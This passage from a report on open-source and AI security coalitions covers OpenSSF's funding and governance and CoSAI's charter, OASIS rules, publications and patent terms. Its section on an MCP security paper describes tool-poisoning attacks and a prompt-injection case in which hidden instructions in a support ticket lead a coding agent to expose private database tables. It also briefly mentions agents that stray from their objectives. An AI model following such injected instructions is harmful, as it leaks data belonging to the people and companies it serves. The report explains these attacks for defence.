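Four other parts never took the form that the plan described. The dashboard was meant to show users the risk in each component in one place. Much of that information is available without it, because Scorecard and other measures exist separately and a Linux Foundation platform now checks about 20,000 repositories against OpenSSF's minimum security standard. Memory-safety errors were behind about 70 per cent of Microsoft's vulnerabilities from 2006 to 2018. The plan budgeted $5.5 million for a first year of rewriting code to address such errors and promoting the results, but OpenSSF instead has a group that publishes guidance. The plan also called for persuading software distributors to pool usage figures that they treat as trade secrets. OpenSSF has instead relied on research studies and a public formula that estimates the importance of 500,000 projects.

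The incident response team is the most surprising omission from the initiatives that OpenSSF listed in 2026, because it addressed the Log4Shell problem directly. The plan called for 30 to 40 vetted experts who could help overwhelmed maintainers at short notice and in confidence. OpenSSF still called the team "proposed" in 2023. Akrites, the newer coalition for confidential vulnerability reports, does some of the work planned for the team.

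### Alpha-Omega and the grants of 2026

Most of the grant money goes through Alpha-Omega, a project associated with OpenSSF that pays for security work at important open-source organisations. By 2023 it had $12.5 million in corporate sponsorship. Its grants often pay for security staff, including at the Python Software Foundation and the Ruby package repository, where volunteers otherwise do much of the maintenance. In 2025 Alpha-Omega directed more than $5.8 million to 14 projects.

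Most of the recipients' work is unglamorous. According to Alpha-Omega's *Quarterly Report Q3 2025* (2025), the Apache Software Foundation tested a safer software release process with six of its project committees that quarter, FreeBSD moved to a newer encryption library, and the Node.js project fixed critical vulnerabilities. A company seeking quick publicity would be unlikely to fund any of this work, which is a good reason to have a common fund.

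OpenSSF also makes smaller grants to its own projects. These rose from $100,000 for five proposals in 2024 to $663,248 for fourteen in 2025, six of which concerned SLSA. Alpha-Omega's awards and these grants totalled about $6.5 million in 2025, roughly 8 per cent of the plan's budget for its second year. That total excludes OpenSSF's spending on staff and courses, and whatever member companies spent in-house.

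In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced another $12.5 million in funding, from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. This funding is separate from the earlier sponsorship of the same amount. The seven funders belong to five corporate groups, since Microsoft owns GitHub, and Google and Google DeepMind share a parent company. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money, which is meant to help maintainers handle the large number of security reports from AI tools.

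### Who runs OpenSSF

OpenSSF is a directed fund of the Linux Foundation, so it is not a separate corporation. OpenSSF's website has carried a charter from November 2023, with a note that the newest version is in the membership contract. A copy of that contract (the *Participation Agreement*) with 2026 fees contains a charter approved on 16 May 2024.

Under that charter, each Premier member (the class that pays most) appoints one person to the governing board. General members elect one representative for every ten companies, up to three. The chair of the technical advisory council and a representative of the nonprofit and government members also have seats, and technical contributors elect one more member. The 2025 annual report lists 20 board members, of whom 15 represented Premier members. None of the 20 worked for Anthropic or OpenAI. Board meetings are private unless the board decides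 otherwise, and most decisions need a simple majority.

The board approves the budget but cannot commit more than OpenSSF has raised. The Linux Foundation holds the money, has the final say over its use and does not have to cover a shortfall. These limits help explain what happened to the plan. OpenSSF could publish a $148 million budget, but it could not borrow against it or order members to pay, so each part had to wait for a willing funder.

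The technical advisory council decides which projects OpenSSF takes on and recommends which should get money. Contributors elect six of its nine members, and the board appoints the other three. Companies under common ownership may hold no more than two of the council's votes. The 2025 annual report lists three council members from Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, which is one over the limit unless one of them had no vote, but by mid-2026 the council had only two members from those companies.

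Each project is managed by its maintainers, not by the board or the council, and anyone may take part without paying. However, none of the working groups that reported a figure for 2025 had more than about 20 regular contributors. People who submit code must certify that they have the right to do so, and the default licences allow anyone to reuse the results. OpenSSF's disclosure policy normally limits secrecy about a flaw to 90 days.

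### Unmet funding and overworked maintainers

OpenSSF admitted in 2023 that putting the plan into action had "faced headwinds", and blamed economic conditions and the fact that many maintainers work in their spare time. The plan was supposed to solve this shortage of time and money, and had described maintainers who could not afford audits or the computers to run scanning tools. In September 2025 OpenSSF and several repositories published an open letter, *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free*, calling for lasting funding. Jack Cable, a former CISA adviser, told Cybersecurity Dive that month that the momentum built since 2022 must not be lost.

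Critics also complain that security programmes create work for volunteers. The plan itself warned that unfunded mandates would struggle to win adoption. It also quoted Eric Brewer of Google, who said the industry was fairly good at finding defects but struggled to get them fixed. AI has made that imbalance worse, because maintainers now receive large numbers of machine-generated reports and have to read each one to find out which ones are worthless. Several of the companies that paid for the 2026 grants sell AI models that can produce such reports.

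Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, said in the grant announcement that money alone would not solve this problem, but that OpenSSF had the people to help maintainers sort the reports. OpenSSF (2026) agreed that grants were not enough, and proposed to judge the programme by whether maintainers could use AI to reduce risk and repair serious flaws faster. OpenSSF argued in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) that AI tools, though not foolproof, had become good enough to speed up security work for projects with few resources. In November it published a guide to finding and fixing flaws with AI.

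OpenSSF has chosen the right test, but its published results don't yet meet it. The achievements it listed beside the grant announcement include members, audits, enrolments and fixes, but not how long a serious repair takes. A fall in the median repair time after March 2026 would be a much better answer to the critics than another count of courses.

### What carries over to AI

The response to Log4Shell in 2022 offers a model for AI coalitions. The flaw alarmed the public, the White House pressed companies to respond, and OpenSSF wrote a plan with cost estimates within five months of the flaw becoming public. OpenSSF moved that quickly because it already had members, staff, a bank account and an antitrust policy. A group that had to agree on those things during the emergency would have spent much of the spring in legal negotiations.

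OpenSSF's model fits AI best where companies share software. Rival AI developers use many of the same open-source libraries and the same protocols for connecting agents to tools, and a flaw in one of these would closely resemble Log4Shell. Some of OpenSSF's tools are already used for AI. Its AI working group built a way to sign AI models, optionally with Sigstore, so that users can detect whether someone has altered a model after release. NVIDIA signs models in its catalogue this way, and CoSAI recommends the approach.

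This approach fits much less well when the danger lies in one company's model. No competitor owned Log4j, anyone could read its code, the flaw was public, and the same fix worked for every user. If a frontier model gave useful help with a biological weapon, only its developer could retrain or withdraw it. Competitors might need to know how the model failed in order to check their own, but publishing the method could help someone cause harm. A discussion of whether to delay the next model would also conflict with the antitrust policy's ban on sharing product plans.

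The incentives also differ. The companies that pledged money in 2022 depended on open-source code, so they were partly paying for their own protection, but their pledges covered only a fifth of the estimated cost. Most of the harm from a misused model could fall on people other than the developer's customers. OpenSSF could also estimate the price of auditing 200 open-source projects because anyone may hire an expert to read public code, but an outside audit of a frontier model needs the developer's permission, whatever the budget.

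## CoSAI's charter, boards and public record under OASIS rules

Google and thirteen other organisations launched CoSAI at the Aspen Security Forum on 18 July 2024. Its founders started with AI systems, whereas OpenSSF came to AI through open-source software. They chose OASIS Open as its host, so OASIS's rules for Open Projects determine who can vote, what CoSAI may turn into a standard and how much of its work the public can see.

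### Founders and sponsors

Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal joined as premier sponsors, a more expensive class. The other eight founders were Amazon, Anthropic, Chainguard, Cisco, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz, according to OASIS (2024). Within three months of the launch, OASIS's directors were asking how to repeat the coalition's success, and a staff member told them that the higher-priced sponsorships had helped revenue, according to board minutes from OASIS (2024).

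CoSAI grew fast at first, then levelled off. It had 35 partners around the time it started its first three workstreams, according to Google's *SAIF Risk Assessment*, and 45 by June 2025, according to CoSAI (2025). OASIS has since put the number at "more than 40".

Meta joined CoSAI as a premier sponsor on 3 February 2026, and CoSAI posted the news on its website. The full press release, OASIS's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026), lists nine other premier sponsors: EY, Google, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, PayPal, Snyk, Trend Micro and Zscaler. Intel was no longer on the premier list by September 2025. Palo Alto Networks joined in June 2025 but was no longer on the list when Meta joined. OASIS gave no reason for either change in its announcements.

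Most of the leading American AI developers are involved in CoSAI, although SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are neither founders nor premier sponsors. Snyk, Trend Micro and Zscaler sell security products, so they would benefit if CoSAI persuades companies to buy more protection for their AI agents.

### What the charter covers

The scope of CoSAI's *OP Charter* is "broad by design". It covers building, integrating, deploying and operating AI systems securely, to reduce AI-specific security risks such as model theft, data poisoning, prompt injection and several attacks on privacy. In a membership inference attack, someone works out whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data. In an inversion attack, someone reconstructs private information from a model's answers or its gradients, the numerical corrections that adjust it during training.

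The charter leaves out misinformation, hallucinations, hateful or abusive content, bias, malware generation, phishing content and other topics in "content safety". Most of these concern what a working AI system produces, while most of the included risks are attacks on the system itself. For example, the charter covers the theft of a bank's fraud-detection model but not a chatbot writing ransomware at a customer's request.

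The charter lists "scaled abuse prevention" as an example of in-scope work but doesn't define it. Phishing content is out of scope, yet a criminal who opens thousands of chatbot accounts to write phishing emails is certainly abusing AI at scale. The charter could be read to include or exclude this case.

The charter mentions neither biological weapons nor loss of control. The founders may have expected others to handle those risks. They named the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of the most capable models, among the organisations CoSAI would work with to avoid duplication.

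The part of the charter closest to frontier AI risk is a workstream called Preparing Defenders for a Changing Cybersecurity Landscape. It is meant to identify what defenders need to spend money on to counter the offensive cyber capabilities of "current and potential AI models", and to update that advice as the models improve. The workstream is mainly for potential victims, so it is consistent with the project's exclusion of malware generation. A hospital could use its advice to decide how fast to install security fixes once AI can turn a newly published flaw into an attack within hours. The workstream's description does not require developers to test a model's hacking ability before release.

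CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* describes somewhat bolder plans. The defenders' workstream proposed recommendations for preventing abuse of public language models, a topic close to the excluded subject of malware. The risk governance workstream proposed "responsible scaling policies", a term AI developers use for commitments to add safeguards as models reach dangerous levels of capability. Such a policy would have been CoSAI's most direct contribution on frontier AI risk, but the main publications CoSAI listed in mid-2026 do not include one.

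### A scope that can shrink but not grow

A project cannot easily correct an omission from its scope. Under rule 5.6 of OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2022), the Project Governing Board may amend the binding scope only to remove an ambiguity or to narrow it. Either change requires a special majority, meaning at least two-thirds of all voting members vote yes and no more than a quarter vote no. CoSAI could clarify or drop "scaled abuse prevention", but it could not add malware generation even if every sponsor agreed.

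The likely reason is that companies on the board have already promised not to enforce certain patents against people who implement specifications within the scope, and a wider scope would enlarge that promise.

The scope limits only standards-track work, meaning documents on the way to becoming specifications or OASIS Standards. CoSAI can also publish a "release", which can contain anything contributors have put in its repositories. It could publish a white paper on stopping models from writing malware as a release without changing the charter. The board could not add the paper to the charter's list of planned deliverables, because additions to that list must be within scope. CoSAI has mostly published papers and frameworks, so Rule 5.6 has probably blocked very little so far.

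Sponsors who wanted a standard on an excluded subject could also start a second Open Project. According to its handbook for Open Projects, OASIS places no limits on subject matter and launches a project within five business days of receiving the final charter. The new project would need its own sponsors and signed agreements, which are routine administrative requirements. OASIS's directors could also change rule 5.6, since amended rules apply to existing projects. At the end of 2024, at least three of the eleven directors came from founders of CoSAI: Cisco, GenLab and NVIDIA.

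The handbook misleadingly advises founders not to let the scope constrain the work, because they can refine the text throughout the project's life. Founders who took that advice and wrote a narrow scope could later only make it narrower.

CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a paper on the protocol that many AI agents use to reach tools and data, excludes general model safety and alignment "beyond their security implications". That wording leaves room for some alignment problems, since an agent that pursues the wrong goal may do the same damage as one hijacked by an attacker, and the same monitoring might catch both. In a strategic update from CoSAI (2025), several board members called for systems that detect when agents depart from their stated objectives, and named both prompt injection and misalignment as things to look for. They compared such agents to untrustworthy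 employees, a problem that corporate security teams already know.

### Who decides

Anyone with a GitHub account can report a mistake in CoSAI's advice on AI agents without signing anything. To rewrite the passage, an engineer at a bank, for example, has to sign a contributor license agreement (CLA), and if the engineer represents the bank, the bank has to sign one too. OASIS must decline the contribution if a required CLA is missing. Neither the engineer nor the bank needs to join OASIS or pay CoSAI.

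A maintainer, who acts as editor of one of CoSAI's repositories, then accepts or rejects the change. Maintainers should follow the technical consensus of the contributors and committees, and the board can remove any who don't do the job. CoSAI's website is inconsistent about who chooses maintainers, naming the governing board in one place and the technical steering committee in another, but under OASIS's rules the board must ensure that every repository has a maintainer.

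The technical steering committee oversees the workstreams and advises the board. J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic co-chair it. Its members represent sponsors, with additional appointed seats for academic, nonprofit and government bodies. By mid-2026 three outside groups had joined: the AI Alliance, the Cloud Security Alliance and OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its work on web security. CoSAI describes the committee as responsible for releases. The committee can prepare and recommend them, but the board must approve them because OASIS does not let a board delegate that approval.

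Each sponsor may appoint one voting member of the Project Governing Board, and the technical steering committee also has one vote. If forty sponsors filled their seats, the committee would have one of 41 votes. The sponsors therefore decide whether CoSAI publishes a document, even when outsiders have written much of it. David LaBianca of Google and Omar Santos of Cisco co-chair the board.

The approval process becomes more demanding as a document moves towards becoming a standard.

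| Step | Notice or review | Decision | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 14 days' notice to all contributors | Board vote or consensus | None on subject matter |
| Project Specification Draft | 14 days' notice to all contributors | Board vote or consensus | At least two sponsors on the board |
| Project Specification | 14 days' notice to everyone involved and to OASIS | Special majority, in an electronic ballot lasting at least seven days | At least two sponsors on the board; OASIS checks the text against its rules |
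| OASIS Standard | Public review, then a call for consent from OASIS's members | Special majority of the board to nominate the text | Three statements from parties that have used the specification |

If the board takes these steps one after another, a text needs at least five weeks to get from the first notice to a Project Specification. The notice periods are short for an outside company that doesn't follow the project closely. Winning the vote may be harder, because on a board with 40 voting members a specification needs 27 votes in favour and fails if 11 members vote against it. Members who don't vote make the 27 harder to reach. The rules let a board suspend the votes of members who are repeatedly absent, which helps a large coalition whose sponsors don't all take part regularly.

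In late 2024 CoSAI set up an Executive Steering Committee of founding and premier sponsors. The committee coordinates how CoSAI spends premier sponsors' dues and manages the seats for organisations that aren't sponsors, according to board minutes from OASIS (2025). CoSAI's public summary of its governance does not mention the committee. The seats matter as much as the money because they are the main way for academics and governments to help steer the work without paying.

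### What the public can see

OASIS has stricter openness rules than many trade associations. Projects must keep all contributions, comments, decisions and records of discussions on tools that OASIS has designated or authorised, and may not hold technical discussions or conduct official business on any other system. The tools must be publicly visible, and every threaded or mailing-list discussion must have a public archive.

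The governing board and the technical steering committee must schedule meetings in advance and let as many contributors attend as is practical. Anyone they exclude can appeal to the OASIS employee who administers Open Projects. After each meeting, both bodies must post a note of its outcomes, which can be very short and doesn't have to include who objected or why. The Linux Foundation's rule on minutes is more demanding in this respect, but it doesn't require the minutes to be public.

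The record is also permanent. Maintainers may mark a contribution as superseded, but nobody may delete it, and the original must remain available. OASIS promises never to restrict access to contributed material, though it does not guarantee its own continued existence and need not keep material that the law requires it to remove. The rules have no exception for material that is lawful but dangerous. If a contributor posted working attack code by mistake, the maintainers could take it out of the current version, but anyone could still find it in the history.

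CoSAI's everyday technical work seems to follow these rules fairly well. In July 2026 CoSAI had eleven GitHub repositories, including one for each workstream and one for administrative documents that lists the sponsors and the members of both governing bodies. It also publishes a calendar of workstream meetings. The workstream on agents has a publicly archived mailing list, according to a copy of the workstream's introductory page, CoSAI's *ws4-secure-design-agentic-systems*.

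The same page invites people to a Slack channel. Anyone with the link can join, but the channel is harder to inspect than a public archive because people have to join to read it. The handbook includes chat among the tools that OASIS offers to projects, so using Slack does not in itself break OASIS's visibility rule. Contributors would probably break the rule if they settled a technical question there and nobody copied the discussion to a public list.

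OASIS expects projects to do business in public view, but the handbook lets a project ask for private discussions for its GitHub teams. The formal rules, which the handbook only supplements, contain no such exception. A team could reasonably use a private channel to plan an event or deal with a complaint about a contributor, but it would find a private debate over what a specification should require much harder to justify.

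An outsider can trace a sentence in a CoSAI paper to the person who wrote it, but may not be able to find out why the sponsors paid for one project and not another. The rule on meeting notes lists the governing board and the technical steering committee, but not a separate committee of sponsors. The Executive Steering Committee is publicly known because OASIS published the minutes of a meeting where OASIS's directors heard about it. The directors keep public minutes and separate minutes for executive sessions.

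### What CoSAI has produced

CoSAI was slow to start publishing. Its charter called for papers surveying the first three workstreams by the end of 2024, but by that December the target had moved to January 2025. CoSAI had published a paper on the AI software supply chain by June 2025, when it also opened its fourth workstream, on agents. It then began publishing faster, and in a review of its second year, CoSAI (2026) listed six main publications. Two companies have also donated tools.

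| Date | Output | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Signing ML Artifacts | Show whether anyone has tampered with a model |
| September 2025 | Risk Map, from Google | Chart the security risks in an AI system and the defences against them |
| October 2025 | AI Incident Response Framework | Help organisations respond to security incidents involving AI |
| January 2026 | Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security | Catalogue threats to agents' connections with tools |
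| February 2026 | Project CodeGuard, from Cisco | Make AI coding agents write safer code |
| March 2026 | The Future of Agentic Security | Describe how businesses use groups of agents, and how to secure them |
| April 2026 | Agentic Identity and Access Management | Control what agents may reach |
| May 2026 | AI Shared Responsibility Framework | Settle who is responsible when an AI system fails |

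The MCP paper shows the kind of work CoSAI does well. MCP lets an AI application request a list of a server's tools with a written description of each, which the model uses to choose a tool. In a tool poisoning attack, someone alters a description so that the model picks a malicious tool or leaks data. Ordinary security software may not detect this because the altered description is just text. The MCP specification advises treating descriptions from unknown servers as untrusted.

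Prompt injection is another threat on the list. Researchers showed that someone could hide instructions in a support ticket at a company using the database service Supabase. When a developer's AI coding tool read the ticket through an MCP server with direct database access, the hidden instructions could make the tool expose private tables. The paper also describes a flaw at the work-management software company Asana that let data pass between customers and affected up to 1,000 companies in 2025.

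The paper recommends limits on what each agent can reach, isolated environments for running tools, checks on where software came from, and logs of what agents do. It warns developers not to rely on a model's training to refuse harmful requests, since attackers can manipulate even capable models. It also warns that asking a person to approve each action, a common safeguard, becomes less effective when people see too many requests and start approving them without reading.

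The paper's abstract refers to "almost forty" threats, but the text lists 34, in groups of seven, eight and nineteen. The board approved the paper on 8 January 2026, yet it has the heading "Status: Draft". CoSAI is preparing a second version, which makes sense because the protocol was only about a year old when the first came out.

The Risk Map began as part of Google's Secure AI Framework. Google had already built a questionnaire that companies could fill out about their AI systems to get a list of likely risks and remedies. OASIS's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) describes the map as a common language for weaknesses that traditional software security often misses. Competitors can now propose changes to the map, which they could not easily do while Google owned it.

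Cisco released Project CodeGuard as open source in October 2025 and donated it to CoSAI four months later. It builds secure practices into the workflow of AI coding agents, so that agents avoid vulnerabilities instead of leaving scanners to find them later. According to Santos (2026), in *Cisco's Donation of Project CodeGuard to CoSAI*, it works with any company's model. Santos works for Cisco and co-chairs the CoSAI board that received the donation, and the other co-chair works for Google. This is not improper, and the charter had anticipated a donation from Google, but Cisco's tool and Google's each began as one sponsor's view of the problem.

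The board members' strategic update of September 2025 was more dramatic than anything in the technical papers. The board members, who did not speak for all of CoSAI, predicted that within 18 months a moderately motivated teenager with $100 of computing credit could carry out the most sophisticated cyberattack imaginable. They also dismissed slowing AI development as a solution because "that ship has sailed". AI companies have since sought an antitrust exemption to slow development.

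One of the update's seven priorities was to establish norms for disclosing AI models' capabilities without helping attackers. This is a central problem in frontier AI risk, and CoSAI is well placed to work on it because its members include several rival developers. None of the six publications in CoSAI's review is devoted to it. Three are about agents, which companies were already deploying and which posed an immediate problem for most of the sponsors.

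### Evidence of adoption

CoSAI's review of its second year has no figures for how many organisations use its guidance. The public signs of interest are modest. In July 2026, the six repositories featured on CoSAI's GitHub page had a total of 453 stars (roughly equivalent to bookmarks) and 137 forks (copies that people make to work on). The workstream on agents had the most of both. These counts could understate readership, since people can download a paper without visiting GitHub, but they are not evidence that anyone has changed how they run an AI system.

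The AI Alliance recommends the MCP paper in its own guide to AI safety and calls it a blueprint for secure agents. The Alliance has a seat on CoSAI's technical steering committee, so its endorsement carries less weight than one from a bank or hospital that had applied the advice. NVIDIA's model signing fits CoSAI's advice, but OpenSSF deserves most of the credit for it.

Changes to MCP would be better evidence that developers follow CoSAI's guidance. CoSAI is working with Anthropic, which created the protocol, and with the engineers who maintain it. If they made a recommended protection the default, it would reach developers who had never heard of CoSAI. The standards track would also produce evidence, because a specification cannot become an OASIS Standard until three parties have stated that they used it. White papers have no such requirement, so CoSAI can publish them without showing that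 anyone follows their guidance.

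## Copyright and patent terms for contributions to CoSAI

A bank that follows CoSAI's advice may need two kinds of permission. Copyright covers the wording of a paper or the code of a program, so the bank needs a licence to copy either. A patent covers a method, and its owner can sue anyone who uses the method, even someone who wrote the code from scratch. CoSAI's copyright terms apply to everything it publishes. Its strongest patent terms apply only to texts the governing board has approved as specifications, but CoSAI has mostly published papers.

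### The four modes that don't apply to CoSAI

Open Projects such as CoSAI use repository licences, contributor licence agreements and a non-assertion covenant, which is a promise not to enforce certain patents against people who implement a specification. Under OASIS's rules for Open Projects, a specification keeps these terms even if it becomes an OASIS Standard. OASIS's intellectual property policy also has four "modes", including one called Non-Assertion, but these govern its Technical Committees, the traditional groups for writing standards, rather than Open Projects.

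OASIS began offering committees a choice of intellectual property modes in 2005, according to National Academies Press, and later expanded the choice to four. A committee names its mode in its charter and must close and start again to change it. Under OASIS Open's *Intellectual Property Rights (IPR) Policy* (2014), the modes apply to "essential claims", the parts of a patent that a product complying with the standard cannot avoid infringing.

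The RAND ("reasonable and non-discriminatory") mode lets patent owners charge royalties. They must offer a licence on fair terms to anyone who asks, but the two sides negotiate those terms. The RF (royalty-free) on RAND Terms mode rules out royalties and fees. The owner may still propose other reasonable conditions, so an implementer may not know all of them before the negotiation.

RF on Limited Terms also rules out royalties and restricts the other conditions to a short list. For example, a patent owner may require the implementer to license its own essential patents in return. Under Non-Assertion, patent owners promise in advance not to enforce their essential claims, so nobody has to request or sign a licence.

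| Terms | Used by | Royalties | Other conditions | What an implementer must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Technical Committees | Allowed | Negotiable | Request a licence |
| RF on RAND Terms | Technical Committees | Not allowed | Negotiable | Request a licence |
| RF on Limited Terms | Technical Committees | Not allowed | From a fixed list | Request a licence |
| Non-Assertion | Technical Committees | Not allowed | None to negotiate | Nothing |
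| Licences, CLAs and covenant | CoSAI and other Open Projects | Not allowed | Those in the repository's licence, such as giving credit | Nothing |

*Open Standards and Open Source*, a set of OASIS slides by McGrath, ranks these terms by the rights they give implementers, from RAND, the narrowest, to the terms for Open Project specifications, the broadest.

### CoSAI's two licences

In its charter, CoSAI (2024) chose CC-BY 4.0 for documents and data and Apache 2.0 for source code and models. CC-BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence, lets anyone copy, adapt and sell the material if they give credit, but it does not license patents. Apache 2.0 gives similar freedom with code and adds a patent licence from each contributor. A bank could paste a CoSAI checklist into its security manual, or build CoSAI code into a product, without asking permission.

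The Eclipse Foundation (2021), another host of open-source projects, points out that the patent licence in Apache 2.0 covers only patents that apply to the contributor's own work, alone or combined with the rest of the project, and only in that program. A company that studied the code and then wrote a separate program to do the same thing could still face a patent claim.

The board chooses the licence for each repository and needs a special majority to add one that the project doesn't already use. *Consultation on Emerging IP issues and practices in Open Projects* (Clark, 2021), a draft note by an OASIS employee, attributes this to board members' heavier patent obligations.

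It can be hard to tell a document from code. OASIS Open's *Cisco Donates Project CodeGuard to Coalition for Secure AI* (2026) describes the donated tool as a framework and ruleset for AI coding agents. A rule that tells an agent in plain English how to store passwords is text, but a machine acts on it. Clark noted this problem in 2021, writing that OASIS may have expected a clearer line between text and machine-executable methods. The classification matters because only Apache 2.0 includes a patent licence. Google's contribution to the Risk Map is easier to classify because OASIS announced it as data, which the charter places under CC-BY 4.0.

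### Who has to sign

When someone first proposes a change to a CoSAI repository, an automated check looks for an individual CLA and presents one to accept if none is on file. The agreement covers everything that person submits, now and in the future. Contributors keep ownership of their work and may use it elsewhere. They declare that they have the right to license it, and they give OASIS a permanent copyright licence in addition to the public licence. OASIS has a practical reason to want its own licence, because it submits standards to bodies such as ISO, which require assurances about rights.

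Employers sign OASIS Open's *Entity Contributor License Agreement* separately for each Open Project. It covers material from employees and other representatives whom the company designates. Without the employer's signature, the patent promises would offer little protection, because the employer usually owns the patents.

OASIS is inconsistent about how strictly it requires a contributor's employer to sign the entity CLA. Its *Contributor License Agreements* page calls the entity CLA "optional", and its *Individual Contributor License Agreement (i-CLA)* warns only that a project "may choose to decline" work from someone whose employer hasn't signed. But the i-CLA refers contributors to the formal rules, which require a refusal, so those rules should prevail.

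A company can end its CLA at any time by email. It could then make no new contributions, but its earlier ones would remain licensed because the copyright licence is irrevocable.

### The two patent promises

Everyone who signs a CLA makes the contributor's promise. If the board approves a specification that includes a company's contribution, the company may not enforce any patent that people necessarily infringe by implementing that contribution. The promise covers independently written programs as well as copies of the original code, so it goes further than Apache 2.0. It does not cover the company's patents on parts of the specification that other people wrote.

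Sponsors with a seat on the board make a second promise, which covers the whole specification. They give up the right to enforce any patent that a compliant product necessarily infringes, even if they wrote none of the text and voted against it. The promise applies only if the specification fell within the charter's scope when the board approved it. CoSAI's scope is wide enough that the promise could eventually cover patents on most areas of AI security. Read literally, the promise also covers specifications that the board approved before the sponsor joined.

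Board members' promises protect only products that comply with every mandatory part of the specification. A start-up that implemented half of it could rely on contributors' promises for the parts it used, but not on board members' promises. This fits poorly with the rule that Open Projects welcome partial implementations.

Under OASIS Open's *OASIS Membership Agreement* for Open Projects, a company can avoid both promises and still be a sponsor if it pays its dues but doesn't sign an entity CLA. It then gets no board seat, its employees can't contribute on its behalf, and OASIS does not list it as having made any licence commitment.

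### Leaving the board and responding to lawsuits

A company that leaves the board remains bound only for draft specifications that the board approved more than seven days before the company left. Together with the 14 days' notice for each draft, this gives a company at least three weeks to search its patents and decide whether to stay, which is not long for a company with thousands of patents.

Technical Committees have the same seven-day rule. Unlike CoSAI's board members, however, a committee member that contributes nothing has no patent obligation until it has spent a total of 60 days on the committee.

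Leaving the board does not end the contributor's promise. Both promises are irrevocable, with one exception. If someone claims, in writing or in a lawsuit, that a company's contribution or the work it contributed to infringes a patent, the company may suspend or revoke its promise to that person, but not to anyone else.

The exception is fairly narrow, which is good for users. Rudin's chapter *Non-Asserts, Pledges, and Covenants* contrasts such clauses with IBM's pledge of 500 patents to open-source software. Anyone who asserted any patent against any open-source software lost the pledge's protection, even if the dispute did not involve IBM. Under CoSAI's terms, a company could sue a sponsor over an unrelated database patent and still rely on the sponsor's promise.

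### A worked example

Suppose a fictional security company, Larkfield, owns two patents. The detection patent covers a way to spot prompt injection by comparing an AI agent's next action with what the user asked for. The logging patent covers a format for recording agents' actions. A Larkfield employee contributes the detection method to CoSAI, and a rival independently proposes the logging format. CoSAI has not approved any earlier specification that needs either patent.

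| Date | Event | Detection patent | Logging patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Larkfield signs the entity CLA and joins the board | Free | Free |
| 1 March | The employee submits the detection method as Apache 2.0 code | Licensed for use in that code | Free |
| 1 June | The board approves a draft specification containing both ideas | No change yet | No change yet, but Larkfield must leave by 8 June to keep it free |
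| 1 September | The board approves the final specification | Not enforceable against anyone who implements the method | Not enforceable against anyone whose product fully complies |
| 1 October | Larkfield leaves the board | No change | No change for this specification |

If Larkfield had left on 5 June, it could still have enforced the logging patent. It could not have enforced the detection patent against people who implement the method in the September specification, because leaving does not undo a contribution.

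Larkfield might also own a patent on a faster method of running the check. If a product could comply without using that method, neither promise would cover the patent. If the employee had included the method in the submitted code, Apache 2.0 would license the patent for that code.

The two patent promises could apply differently if CoSAI later wrote a second version with new features. The contributor's promise covers any CoSAI specification that includes the detection method. The board member's promise continues only for the earlier draft and for maintenance editions, which OASIS's policy for committees defines as corrections that add no features. Users of the logging format might therefore need legal advice before upgrading.

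### What changes for a guidance paper

Now suppose the board publishes the detection method only as a description in a guidance paper. CoSAI would issue the paper as a release, which has no specification covenant. CC-BY 4.0 would let a bank copy the description, but Larkfield would not have promised anything about either patent. Larkfield could, in principle, promote its method through CoSAI and then demand royalties from the bank for using it. A court might hold that conduct against Larkfield, but the bank would first have to defend a lawsuit.

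OASIS Open's *Intellectual Property Rights (IPR) Policy FAQ* tells committees to choose an IPR mode even if they plan to write only best-practice documents, because such a document may describe a patented method. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) presents CoSAI's work on model signing and incident response as publications and frameworks, so the covenant probably does not apply to them.

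Most of CoSAI's advice probably carries little practical risk. Limiting an agent's access and keeping logs are old security practices, and a sponsor that sued people for following the coalition's recommendations would lose much of its standing with customers. The risk is greater for a new technical method, such as a better way to detect hijacked agents. CoSAI could reduce that risk by publishing the method as Apache 2.0 code, or reduce it much further by taking the method through the votes needed for a specification.

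### What to say on a call

OASIS Open's *Join an Open Project* page advises sponsors to sign the entity CLA before they take part in board meetings, so that the project's open-source licence covers any contributions, "even verbal ones". The agreement itself is narrower, applying to material that someone sends, posts or "otherwise explicitly" submits for inclusion. A passing remark probably doesn't qualify, but an engineer who says "you should add our method to section three" may well have made a contribution.

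For a company on the board, speaking up adds little to its patent obligations, because its promise will cover the whole specification anyway. It can matter more for a company that has signed a CLA but has no board seat. If its engineer explains a patented method and another participant writes it down, the company may have made a promise about a patent that would otherwise have stayed outside the specification. The agreement does not specify whose contribution that would be.

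The entity CLA requires signatories to accept that Open Projects and their repositories are public, and a licence cannot make a disclosed method secret again. In many countries, an inventor who publicly describes an invention before applying for a patent also loses the right to one. A cautious AI company would therefore decide before a meeting what its engineers may describe, and file any patent application first. It would also have them submit ideas in writing, to avoid later disputes about who contributed what.

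### Protection against patent ambush

Without terms like these, a participant could carry out what lawyers call a patent ambush, hiding a patent while helping to write a standard and then demanding royalties once others had built products around it. *Intellectual Property Rights and Standard Setting* (Updegrove, 2007) describes this tactic and the simpler problem of members who refuse to license their patents on workable terms after the group has adopted the standard. CoSAI's board members cannot profit from either tactic once a specification is final, because they have already promised not to enforce the patents needed to implement it.

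A royalty-free offer may not be enough for open-source projects. In 2004 Microsoft proposed Sender ID, a system for checking where email came from, and said it would charge no royalties. But the licence did not let users pass their rights on, which open-source projects need to do whenever they distribute code. The Apache Software Foundation and Debian refused to implement the system, and the IETF working group rejected it. Rudin, who works for Microsoft, says the affair damaged trust in the company for years. CoSAI's terms avoid this problem because developers can read them all before writing any code.

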